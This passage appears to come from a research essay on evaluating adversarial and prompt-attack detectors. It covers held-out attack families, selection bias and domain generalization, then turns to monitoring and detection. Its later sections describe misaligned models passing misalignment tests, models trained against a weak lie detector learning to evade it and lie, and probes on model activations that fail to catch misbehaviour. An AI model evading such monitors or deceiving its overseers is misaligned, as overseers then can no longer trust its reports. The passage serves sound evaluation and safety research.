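Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher average, but that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L∞ network averages 10.4% and the L2 network 10.2%. The JPEG attack changes the image's compressed code, which describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of wave patterns. Converting pixels into this form is roughly a rotation, which preserves L2 distances but not L∞ ones, so the JPEG attack may be similar to the L2 attacks used in training. As with S10 in ASVspoof, a single attack strongly affects the average, but here that attack is probably one that resembles the training attacks.

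In another comparison in the same work, the ranking of two networks reversed when the attack was optimized instead of random. When the programs drew effects such as snow at random, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, a method that alters the training pictures, scored 60.2%, against 43.2% for the L2-trained network. When PGD was used to search for damaging details within the same kinds of effects, the DeepAugment network scored 3.0% and the L2-trained network 13.9%.

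DINOv2 had the highest UA2 on the benchmark, 27.7%, although it was trained on a large collection of unlabelled images with no adversarial training. It also kept 15.3% accuracy under an L∞ attack with PGD, but AutoAttack, a stronger set of search methods, reduced this to zero, so PGD had missed damaging changes. PGD may have missed some in the core attacks too, in which case 27.7% is too high.

### Absent by name, present in the training pictures

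Random snow, blur and noise are called corruptions. The usual defence is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures to the training set. *ImageNet-C*, the standard test, applies 15 corruptions at five strengths. Developers normally remove from training any augmentation that is also one of the test corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that a network can see something very like a test corruption during training even when that corruption isn't on the list of augmentations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Colour changes didn't help, but geometric ones, such as shifting the picture, helped a great deal. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of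 a picture, and overlaid copies that are slightly out of line look like a blur.

To measure this kind of similarity, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with only default augmentation. They applied an alteration to a fixed sample of pictures and recorded the average change in the activations of the network's last hidden layer. That average change represents the alteration, and the distance between two such averages shows how alike two alterations are to the network. For a whole augmentation scheme, they drew 100,000 sample alterations, a, and took the one closest to the average for the corruption, c:

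minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

They used the closest sample rather than the scheme's average because even a little similar training data has a large effect. In one experiment, they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels over the picture. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. A few examples that resemble a sealed family of attacks can therefore undo its separation from the training data, even when the training set is large.

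Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6. The correlation was poor for brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between ordinary pictures. Despite its name, glass blur behaved like noise because it shuffles nearby pixels, so its distance from Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise to square patches, was small.

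If augmentations work partly by resembling the test corruptions, they should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new ones and selected the ten that were farthest from *ImageNet-C* in the network's features, with strengths that gave an ordinary network about the same average error as before. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed. The table gives the errors on the old and new sets, in per cent:

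| Augmentation | *ImageNet-C* | Dissimilar set | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

On the old set, AugMix and Patch Gaussian each beat default training by about nine points. On the new set, AugMix's lead falls to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1. Five other networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Similarity may not explain the whole drop, since developers could also have chosen augmentations because they scored well on *ImageNet-C*.

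*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still a dominant approach to corruptions. Researchers still count a corruption as unseen if no corruption of that name was used in training. *Generalist++* (2025), which presents an adversarial training method, describes every corruption in the CIFAR version of this test as unseen in training. But those corruptions include pixel noise, and adversarial training also makes small changes to pixels, so some of the corruptions may be fairly close to the training data.

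Pretraining data can also contain examples that resemble the held-out attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that more training data helped much more with drawings and other artistic versions of objects than with noise, blur and weather effects. The paper suggests that this is because large image collections already contain some of that art.

### A formal definition of an unforeseen attack

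*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) argues that the word "unforeseen" is used too loosely. Perceptual adversarial training, an earlier method, limits how much an attacker can change a picture, using an estimate of how different the two versions look to people. Its developers reported robustness to L∞, L2, recolouring and warping attacks that they hadn't used in training. Dai and colleagues point out that the training attack was stronger than all of these and already contained a large part of them.

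Their definition starts from a threat model, the set of altered versions of each picture that an attacker may use. The learner trains on a source threat model, S, and the attacker uses a target threat model, T. T counts as unforeseen only if it contains everything in S and something more. L_S and L_T are the average losses when the attacker picks the version of each picture with the highest loss from S and T, respectively. Since T includes S, L_T is at least as large as L_S, and the problem is to limit the difference.

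Dai and colleagues split the network into a part h, which turns a picture into features, and a part that classifies those features. They define the variation of h over T as the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

V(h, T) = average over x of max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

The bound is then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

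where σ is the most that the classifier's output can change per unit change in the features, and ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in that output. To see why it holds, take the worst version of a picture in T and the worst in S. Both belong to T, so their features are no farther apart than the greatest distance in T. Multiplying by σ limits the difference in output, and multiplying by ρ limits the difference in loss.

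A learner who doesn't know T can't calculate V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an "expansion function", s, such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the learner might produce. Reducing variation over the known attack then lowers the bound for the unknown one. Such a function may not exist. For example, if the learner trains only on unaltered pictures, V(h, S) is zero for every network, however large V(h, T) is. Dai and colleagues prove that the function exists for linear feature extractors under certain conditions, when the source and added attacks are of the L1, L2 or L∞ kind, but say it is unclear whether it exists for neural networks.

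Dai and colleagues found a straight line that could serve as the function for 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks, in each of four pairs of threat models. But they drew it by measuring both the source and target threat models, and the targets were only L2 and L∞ changes. For a sealed family with a new mechanism, nobody can check the assumption without opening it. They also acknowledge that the bound can be loose and a poor predictor of the actual loss.

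The bound nonetheless led to a useful training method, which penalizes variation over the source. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on L2 attacks was right 0.76% of the time when the attacker could also warp the picture. The penalty raised this to 34.40% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.49% to 85.21%. In some other networks, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell much more, by up to 13 points.

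The definition specifies how much more the attacker can do, but not whether the additional attacks work differently. Raising an L∞ limit from 8/255 to 12/255 creates an unforeseen threat model, even though the attack is the same one at greater strength. In one network, this change cut accuracy from 47.47% to 28.09%. Letting the attacker recolour pictures also counts as unforeseen, but the same network's accuracy stayed at 47.47%.

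### What makes two families distinct

Researchers can group attacks by the algorithm that produces them, by how the altered images look, by how close they are in a network's feature space, or by whether a defence against one attack also works against another. These criteria often give different groupings.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) holds out attacks by algorithm. It trains a detector on attacks from PGD and a simpler gradient method, then reports 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy on four others, which it calls unseen attack families. One of these, the Carlini–Wagner attack, solves a different optimisation problem from PGD, but it too searches for a small change to the pixels. If the algorithm defined the family, snow and warping in ImageNet-UA would be one family, since both use PGD. In a further test, the attacks targeted a different network from the one used in training, and one of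 the rival detectors lost about 17 points on every attack. Its accuracy on the four "unseen" attacks had been at least 89.5% on the original network, so the new algorithms could have lowered it by at most 10.5 points, less than the change of network did.

Counting attacks by algorithm also inflates the number of families. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests networks on 23 types of perturbation. Twelve of these come from running four search algorithms under three size limits, and they would count as only three types if classified by the changes they allow.

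Grouping attacks by appearance is closer to what most people mean by a different kind of attack, but it puts random snow in the same group as snow optimised with PGD to cause errors, even though the two call for different defences.

A defender most needs to know whether a defence transfers to attacks it was not trained on. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports training detectors of faked images on several attacks, leaving out one at a time. Attacks became more successful whichever one was left out, which suggests that training on each attack gave the detectors some protection that the others didn't. But whether a family is new depends on the defence. JPEG attacks are nearly a known family for a defence trained on L2 attacks, but largely new for one trained on L∞ attacks. Researchers also have to open a sealed family to measure transfer to it, and if they do so with the defence under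 test, the family can no longer serve as a held-out test. If they then count only the attacks that defeat the defence as "new", every defence will fail on new families by definition.

Feature distance seems the most objective of the four, but researchers still choose the network, the layer and the distance threshold. A developer who wants a good result can choose whichever criterion puts easy attacks in the "unseen" group, and a critic can do the reverse. Mintun and colleagues limited this freedom by fixing their selection rule first, but one of their ten dissimilar corruptions, blue sample noise, still resembles impulse noise from the old set, although the measure put the two far apart. Every augmentation they tested improved performance on blue sample noise. Without it and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment's gain over default training would almost vanish, with 57.3% error against 57.4%.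 They presented this as a hypothetical benchmark and kept both corruptions in the real one.

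## Choosing a model by its score on the test family

Keeping an attack family out of training doesn't protect the test if researchers then publish whichever detector scores best on that family. The published score will be too high on average, even though no detector was trained on those attacks.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A detector's measured recall on a family is the sum of three parts:

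measured recall = general quality + luck with the family + sampling noise

General quality is the detector's average recall over many attack families. Luck with the family is the difference between that average and the detector's true recall on the test family. For example, a detector may rely on a feature that planted instructions happen to change a lot but most other attacks barely change. Sampling noise arises because the test contains a limited number of attacks, so another sample from the same family would give a slightly different result.

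If the researchers test a single detector that they chose beforehand, noise may push its score up or down, but these errors cancel out on average. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a check on model updates, similarly notes that a validation score is unbiased for one fixed model, but that the highest of many noisy scores overstates, on average, how well the chosen model performs on new data.

The size of the error is easy to estimate. Suppose that all the candidates have the same general quality, q, that their luck with the family has a standard deviation of τ, and that the test contains n attacks. If luck and noise are independent and roughly normal, the winner's expected score is about

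q + c × √(τ² + q(1 − q)/n)

Here q(1 − q)/n is the variance that sampling noise adds, and c is the expected largest of a set of random draws from a standard normal distribution, one per candidate. With 20 candidates, c is 1.87.

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains 20 equally good detectors, each with a true recall of 0.60 averaged over attack families. Each detector's true recall on a given family varies by chance around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The team tests the detectors on 200 attacks from one family, which adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 0.035. The combined standard deviation is about 0.061. The highest of 20 scores is expected to be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected detector's expected score is 0.60 + 1.87 × 0.061, or about 0.71. On a fresh family, its expected score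 is 0.60, the same as for the other 19.

A larger test set doesn't solve this. With unlimited attacks the sampling noise disappears, but the luck remains, and the winner's expected score is still 0.60 + 1.87 × 0.05, or about 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score, 200 attacks | Winner's expected score, unlimited attacks | Winner's expected score on a fresh family |
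|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

If the team tested the winner of the 20 on new attacks from the same family, its expected recall would be about 0.68. The drop from 0.71 is due to sampling noise. The remaining 0.08 of its lead over the average candidate is a real advantage in catching this family's planted instructions, but it doesn't measure how well the detector handles other mechanisms.

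Testing on more families helps more than testing on more attacks. If the team had 800 attacks from one family, the winner's expected score would be 0.70. If it had 200 attacks from each of four families and chose the detector with the best average, luck and noise would both halve, and the expected score would be 0.66.

The calculation assumes each candidate's luck is independent. Twenty versions of one classifier that differ only in their random seeds probably share many strengths and weaknesses. These shared traits move all their scores together and don't affect which one wins, so the bias would be smaller. The bias could also be much larger than in the illustration, because nobody knows τ without testing on several families. In ASVspoof 2015, for instance, S10 separated detectors that were almost equally good on the other nine attacks.

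### Corrections that deal with only part of the bias

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures the effect of choosing by test score on 2,047 benchmark datasets. For each dataset, the author drew ten configurations at random from a set of 19, including random forests and decision trees, and picked the one with the best AUC on the test set. The author then compared that AUC with the cross-validated AUC of a single configuration picked at random. The test-selected score was higher in 92% of the datasets. The average difference was 0.94 times the standard deviation of the differences across datasets, and 0.92 times in a repeat analysis on a held-out split. Some of this difference must come from picking a better model, since the best of ten configurations is usually better than a random one. The comparison also involves no change of mechanism, so it does not measure luck with the family.

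A withheld task can also influence the choice of a system's inputs. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) examines ModelGPT and SWAB, two methods for predicting which of several vision-language models will do best on a given task. Their developers left the target task out when they fitted the predictor, but chose its input features by how well it ranked models on a set of tasks that included the target. Both methods also took each model's accuracy on ImageNet as an input. ImageNet was itself a target task, so for that task the predictor received the answer. The paper corrects the test by repeating the feature selection for each target without that target, and by removing ImageNet from the targets.

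Statisticians have several ways to correct for selection. *BRIDGE* lists nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection procedure on different parts of the data and scores each selected model on examples not used to choose it. This estimates the performance of the procedure rather than that of the deployed model. Post-selection inference adjusts the estimate for how researchers chose the model, and cross-fitting uses separate data to choose and evaluate models. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents a method that gives valid estimates even when researchers shortlist candidates and assess them on the same data.

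If a team has attacks from only one family, none of these corrections can remove the whole bias. In the illustration, a perfect correction would bring the winner's score down from 0.71 to 0.68, its true recall on that family. It couldn't bring the score down to 0.60, because attacks from one family contain no information about how much a detector's recall varies between families.

### Three ways to choose a model for an unseen domain

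Researchers in domain generalization face the same problem. They train a classifier on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain absent from training. For example, a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons might have to label sketches. The researchers have to choose hyperparameters without a validation set from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that some earlier papers didn't say how they had done this, so they may have used the test data.

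Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for selecting a model. In training-domain validation, researchers set aside part of each training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the combined parts. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation, like leave-one-family-out, omits each training domain in turn. Researchers choose the hyperparameters with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains, then retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population of domains. In test-domain validation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the oracle method, researchers choose the model that does best on a sample from the test domain.

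The study covered nine training algorithms and seven datasets, with each domain in turn as the test domain. For every combination, the researchers tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study twice more with new random choices, because one algorithm may beat another only through a lucky search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

The table gives percentage accuracies for two of the algorithms, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization (IRM). Ordinary training minimises the total error over all training domains, while IRM is designed to find features on which the same classifier works best in every domain. Coloured MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the relation between picture and label changes from one domain to another. The rows for the other six datasets are averages calculated from the published figures.

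| Algorithm and data | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training, all seven datasets | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM, all seven datasets | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary training, Coloured MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM, Coloured MNIST | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary training, other six | 69.5 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
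| IRM, other six | 68.4 | 67.3 | 69.0 |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM does no better than ordinary training when models are selected by training-domain validation, but it leads by almost 12 points when they are selected by test-domain validation. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain and compared it with ordinary training tuned on the training domains would report a gain of 18 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against such comparisons. With test-domain validation, IRM also has a small lead across all seven datasets, but this comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, since IRM trails on the other six.

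Under all three rules, none of the eight specialised algorithms beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Choosing the model on the test domain raised ordinary training's score by about two points, so researchers who select models this way could easily mistake the effect of selection for progress.

This two-point gain is probably real on the test domains. The researchers chose models on 20% of the pictures in the test domain and measured their accuracy on the other 80%, so sampling noise in the 20% couldn't inflate the result. This accuracy corresponds to the 0.68 in the illustration. It is a fair estimate for pictures from that domain, but too high for a domain that wasn't used to choose the model.

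Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also limited how much the test domain could influence the choice. Each algorithm got 20 queries, one for each hyperparameter setting. They trained every network for the same fixed number of steps and considered only its final version, so they couldn't use the test domain to decide when to stop. They note that without some limit, one could train on the test domain. They still don't consider the method valid for benchmarking, and they ask anyone who uses it to label the results clearly. The limit can also make the results too low, because 20 settings may not include a good one. And it doesn't remove the bias, since choosing among 20 equally good candidates in the illustration raised the winner's score by 9 to 11 points.

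Leave-one-domain-out validation chose worse models on average than training-domain validation. For ordinary training, most of the difference comes from one artificial dataset, Coloured MNIST, and leaving it out reduces the difference from 3.2 points to 0.8. The average therefore doesn't show whether leave-one-family-out validation would choose better or worse attack detectors than validation on the training families.

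Later benchmarks have kept test-domain results as a reference. *HAROOD* (2025), which tests programs that recognise human activities from sensor data, mainly uses training-domain validation. It also reports test-domain selection as the best result a method could reach with the given settings, but says this isn't a valid way to benchmark. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) doesn't let its selection rules use any information about the altered pictures in the test. The researchers also decide beforehand whether a high or a low value of each measure counts as good. If they decided this after seeing the results, a measure that ranked the models backwards would look useful.

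### Choosing without looking at the test family

A team that keeps its sealed family out of model selection can choose its detector by validating on the development families, but the detector that does best on known attacks may not do best on new ones. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested whether a property of the trained network could help find the best model when validation fails.

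Nagarsekar and colleagues used biological data, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule can cross a layer of intestinal cells or how well a variant of a protein works. In each run they trained 48 small networks with different hyperparameters, and every selection rule chose from the same 48. Their main measure averages the squared activations in each hidden layer, then averages over layers. Theory links activations to how sharply the error changes when the network's last layer of weights changes, and researchers have long associated low sharpness with good performance on new data. They expected the measure to become more useful as validation became less reliable.

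They fixed the tasks, number of runs, training settings and main measure in a protocol file before the first confirmatory run. They also recorded the file's cryptographic hash, a string that would change if anyone edited the file, beside every result. The preregistered analysis covered four tasks. It compared validation with two other rules, one that used the new measure alone and one that added together each network's rank on validation and on the new measure. A negative change in the table means a lower error on the test data than validation achieved, and the counts are runs in which the rule did better, worse or the same:

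| Task | New measure alone: median change | Better / worse / same | Validation plus new measure: median change | Better / worse / same |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lipophilicity (mismatch) | −0.0009 | 12 / 5 / 3 | −0.0005 | 11 / 2 / 7 |
| Caco2 (scaffold) | −0.0189 | 11 / 7 / 2 | 0.0000 | 7 / 3 / 10 |
| Amylase | −1.3934 | 20 / 0 / 0 | −0.3863 | 13 / 2 / 5 |
| Hydrophobic Core | +0.1634 | 12 / 18 / 0 | +0.7251 | 5 / 22 / 3 |

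The measure alone beat validation significantly on one task, Amylase, where it won all 20 runs. But the networks it chose there had collapsed. In the typical one, 99.8% of the hidden units gave zero on every training example in the sample, and the network predicted almost the same value for every protein, so it was useless for telling good variants from bad ones. Its error was low only because the average of the training data happened to be close to the best available guess. A team that chose an attack detector by recall alone could make the same mistake, since a detector that flags every input has perfect recall.

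Adding the measure to validation significantly improved results on three tasks but significantly worsened them on Hydrophobic Core, where the researchers most needed help. Validation had failed on that task, with a correlation of −0.10 between the networks' rankings by validation error and by test error. The researchers had trained the networks on proteins that worked badly and tested them on proteins that worked better than any in training.

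The plan had no rule for excluding collapsed networks. Nagarsekar and colleagues wrote one after they saw the Amylase result, called it post hoc, and kept the unfiltered analysis as the main one. With the exclusion, the measure's win on Amylase was no longer significant, but the combined rule's harm on Hydrophobic Core was significant. They also disclose that if they had counted a fifth, similar task alongside their four in the statistical correction, the combined rule's gains on Lipophilicity and Caco2 would no longer have been significant. The study covers small networks and biological data, so it is weak evidence that this measure would fail for attack detectors, but it shows how selecting by a measure that looks sensible can lead to a bad model.

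The researchers built the Lipophilicity test from molecules whose core structures were absent from training and validation, so they expected validation to fail. The validation ranking still carried over to the test, with a correlation of 0.72. A new family can therefore be harder than the development families without changing which candidate is best, in which case a team loses little by choosing on the development families. The loss was larger on Hydrophobic Core. After collapsed networks were excluded, the median error was 22.9 for the network chosen on validation data and 20.6 for the best network available, which could be identified only from the test data.

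### The case for selecting with a misalignment test

AI safety researchers disagree about how much harm selection does. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and a misalignment test tries to detect this. Many researchers worry that if developers train a model to pass such a test, it will learn to pass while staying misaligned. Choosing among finished models by their test results may seem like a gentler form of the same mistake. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that it is far safer, in a post that the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

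In MacDermott's example, developers have a list of training ideas, and 10% of the models these ideas produce are aligned. Their test is right 90% of the time, so it passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A small change to a misaligned model's parameters can also turn a fail into a pass. If the developers penalise the model during training for failing the test, training will probably produce such a change, and the chance that the model is aligned will stay at about 10%.

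Suppose developers leave the test out of training, run it on each finished model, and discard any model that fails. Of every 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. Half of the 18 models that pass are therefore aligned, so selection has raised the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. It can do this because nothing in training pushed the misaligned models towards passing.

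The benefit shrinks if aligned models are rarer or the test is weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance of alignment only from 1% to about 2% (odds of 2 to 99). MacDermott accepts this objection. His argument shows that selection is safer than training with the same test, but not that the selected model will be safe.

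The 50% figure also assumes that each new model has a 10% chance of being aligned, however many earlier models have failed. In practice, one group of researchers probably wrote all the ideas on the list, so the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose the developers think the share of aligned models is equally likely to be 19% or 1%. The average is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 28% chance, because the nine failures make the 1% share more likely.

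Real developers also use earlier results to decide what to try next, and many rounds of this make selection more like training. Always keeping the model with the highest score also selects more strongly for a high test score than taking the first model above a fixed threshold.

One published reply to MacDermott is that training on the test can be the better choice. The argument uses the same rule of probability, written as odds:

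odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Training on the test will usually lower the ratio, but it may also raise the odds before the test. If it made every model pass, the ratio would be 1 and the test would be uninformative. But if it also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, developers would be better off than with selection, which gives them a 50% chance of an aligned model. This might happen if training on the test began early, when the model was still too weak to cheat.

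Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. A company that spends billions of dollars on each model may not be willing to discard the ones that fail.

There is some evidence on how training affects the odds and the ratio. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which the research group FAR trained models with the help of a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learnt to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when the training method kept the model close to its honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. So training against a strong detector may work, but training against a weak one can be disastrous. FAR could tell these outcomes apart only because it had another way of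 knowing which answers were lies.

### A better model, and evidence about how good it is

Selecting a model by its score on an attack family can improve the model even when that score is no longer sound evidence of its performance on unseen attacks. In the first illustration, all 20 detectors were equally good, so selection couldn't help. If their general quality also varies, with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's expected score is about 0.75 on the selection family and about 0.66 on a fresh family. The team gains 6 points of recall on attacks in general by selecting this way, but it would overstate the detector's performance by 9 points if it published the winning score as a result on unseen attacks.

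This is why MacDermott's argument doesn't conflict with the case for sealed families. His 50% is the right estimate after the developers have selected a model, because it accounts for the misaligned models that pass by mistake. The developers would wrongly count the pass twice if they chose a model because it passed and then cited the pass as a reason to put the chance above 50%. Repeating the same test may add nothing, since a misaligned model that passed once may pass again for the same reason. Passing a second test with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%, while passing one with exactly the same errors would leave it at 50%.

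*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours using some imperfect measures of good behaviour in training and keeping others for evaluation. It adds that a measure can be partly held out, depending on how far its errors coincide with those of the measures used in training. For example, if developers train a model against a fixed probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), a new probe fitted to the finished model will probably still work. But the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, quoted in the essay, worries that refitting the probe every hundred steps or so may teach the model to represent things in ways that no such probe can read. A new probe fitted after such training would have played no part in it, just as a sealed attack family plays no part in fitting, but it would probably miss the same misbehaviour as the earlier probes.

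## Prompt-attack detectors with whole datasets withheld

Probes on a model's activations can also detect attacks in its input. Researchers usually train and test such detectors on public collections of prompts, so a whole collection is the easiest thing to withhold. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) withheld one collection at a time, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had done with domains. The probe was almost perfect on new prompts from the collections it was trained on and clearly worse on prompts from withheld collections.

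### Eighteen datasets and a linear probe

Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench contain plain requests for harmful help, and WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks. BIPIA, LLMail and InjecAgent contain instructions planted in emails, tables, code or the output of software tools. Mosscap contains people's attempts to extract a password from a model. The benign datasets include Enron, a collection of company emails, and Dolly, a set of ordinary questions and instructions. Gandalf, a tiny dataset, used the same password set-up as Mosscap, so Fomin merged the two for testing, leaving 17 datasets.

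Each prompt went through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fomin recorded the activations in layer 31 at the last token of the user's message, which gives a list of 4,096 numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

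P(attack) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of coefficients, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting changes only w and b, not the language model. If attacks shift the activations in a consistent direction, the weighted sum will reflect that shift.

Fomin first tested the probe by five-fold cross-validation, shuffling all the prompts into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, which withholds each dataset in turn.

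Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign text, so they have no AUC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds to get the second figure. The pooled AUC therefore compares attacks scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by another, and it can fall just because the probes' scores are scaled differently. But a deployed detector needs one threshold for text from every source, so inconsistent scores are still a weakness. Among the six datasets with both classes, the AUC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

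Across four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen models), the gap between the two tests was 8 to 16 percentage points. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B labelled 83.0% of withheld prompts correctly at its better layer, against 81.8% for the 8B model. Results on single datasets depended heavily on the model. The smallest Qwen model's probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma caught nearly all of them.

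Six datasets come with official test sets, which allow a direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the Llama-3.1-8B probe labelled correctly:

| Dataset | Rest of the dataset used in training | Whole dataset withheld | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
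| deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of it, so a gap of one or two points means little. The Enron result matters most for anyone planning to use the probe. All the Enron emails are benign, so every error on them is a false positive, and the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was withheld from training. A company that screened its staff's email with this probe could expect the higher rate if its emails differed as much from the training data as Enron's did.

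### How a probe can score well by recognising the source

Every Enron email in the collection is benign and every Mosscap prompt is an attack. Anything that marks a text as an Enron email, such as a signature block, therefore predicts the correct label in training, and also in cross-validation because the test emails come from Enron too. All Mosscap prompts begin with the same instructions about a secret password, so a probe can label them correctly by recognising those instructions, whatever the user then writes.

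The published counts show how well a program could perform using only the dataset each prompt comes from. If it gave each prompt a score equal to the share of attacks in that dataset, which is 1 for Mosscap, 0 for Enron and 0.3 for SafeGuard, it would label about 90% of the 105,000 prompts correctly and have an AUC of about 0.97.

Fomin found that the dataset is easy to recognise. A classifier trained on the same layer-31 activations named each prompt's source correctly 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. This doesn't prove that the attack probe relied on recognising datasets, but a score of 0.996 can't rule it out.

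Single-class datasets explain only part of the gap. When Fomin compared the two tests on five mixed datasets, leaving out BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are attacks, the average gap was still 12.5 points. Attacks and benign prompts in a mixed dataset may come from different writers or templates, and a new dataset also has different attacks and labelling rules.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-on "skills" for AI agents, found a similar gap between random splits and splits by source. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for class balance, and again when they removed known traces of how the examples were constructed. They concluded that detectors are sensitive to the source, but that the source is too closely tied to attack type, benign examples and labelling for them to identify a single cause.

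### Measuring a feature's dependence on one dataset

To look for shortcuts inside the probe, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features. There are 131,072 of them here, and only about 47 are active at a time. Ideally each responds to one recognisable thing, such as role-play or an email header. Fomin fitted a probe to these features and checked how much each coefficient depended on any single dataset:

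r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the coefficient of feature j when the probe is trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient when dataset i is withheld. The ratio measures how much of the coefficient remains without that dataset, and the coefficient retention, r_j, is the lowest ratio across the withheld datasets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature's coefficient is 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Dolly, 1.7 without BIPIA and 0.4 without Mosscap. The ratios are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, so its retention is 0.20, and most of its influence came from Mosscap. If the last coefficient were −0.4, retention would be −0.20, and without Mosscap the feature would count as evidence against an attack.

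Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most important features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama share would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on benign text as on attacks, so a simple check might have exposed them. The other six were more active on attacks and looked useful until Fomin removed a particular dataset.

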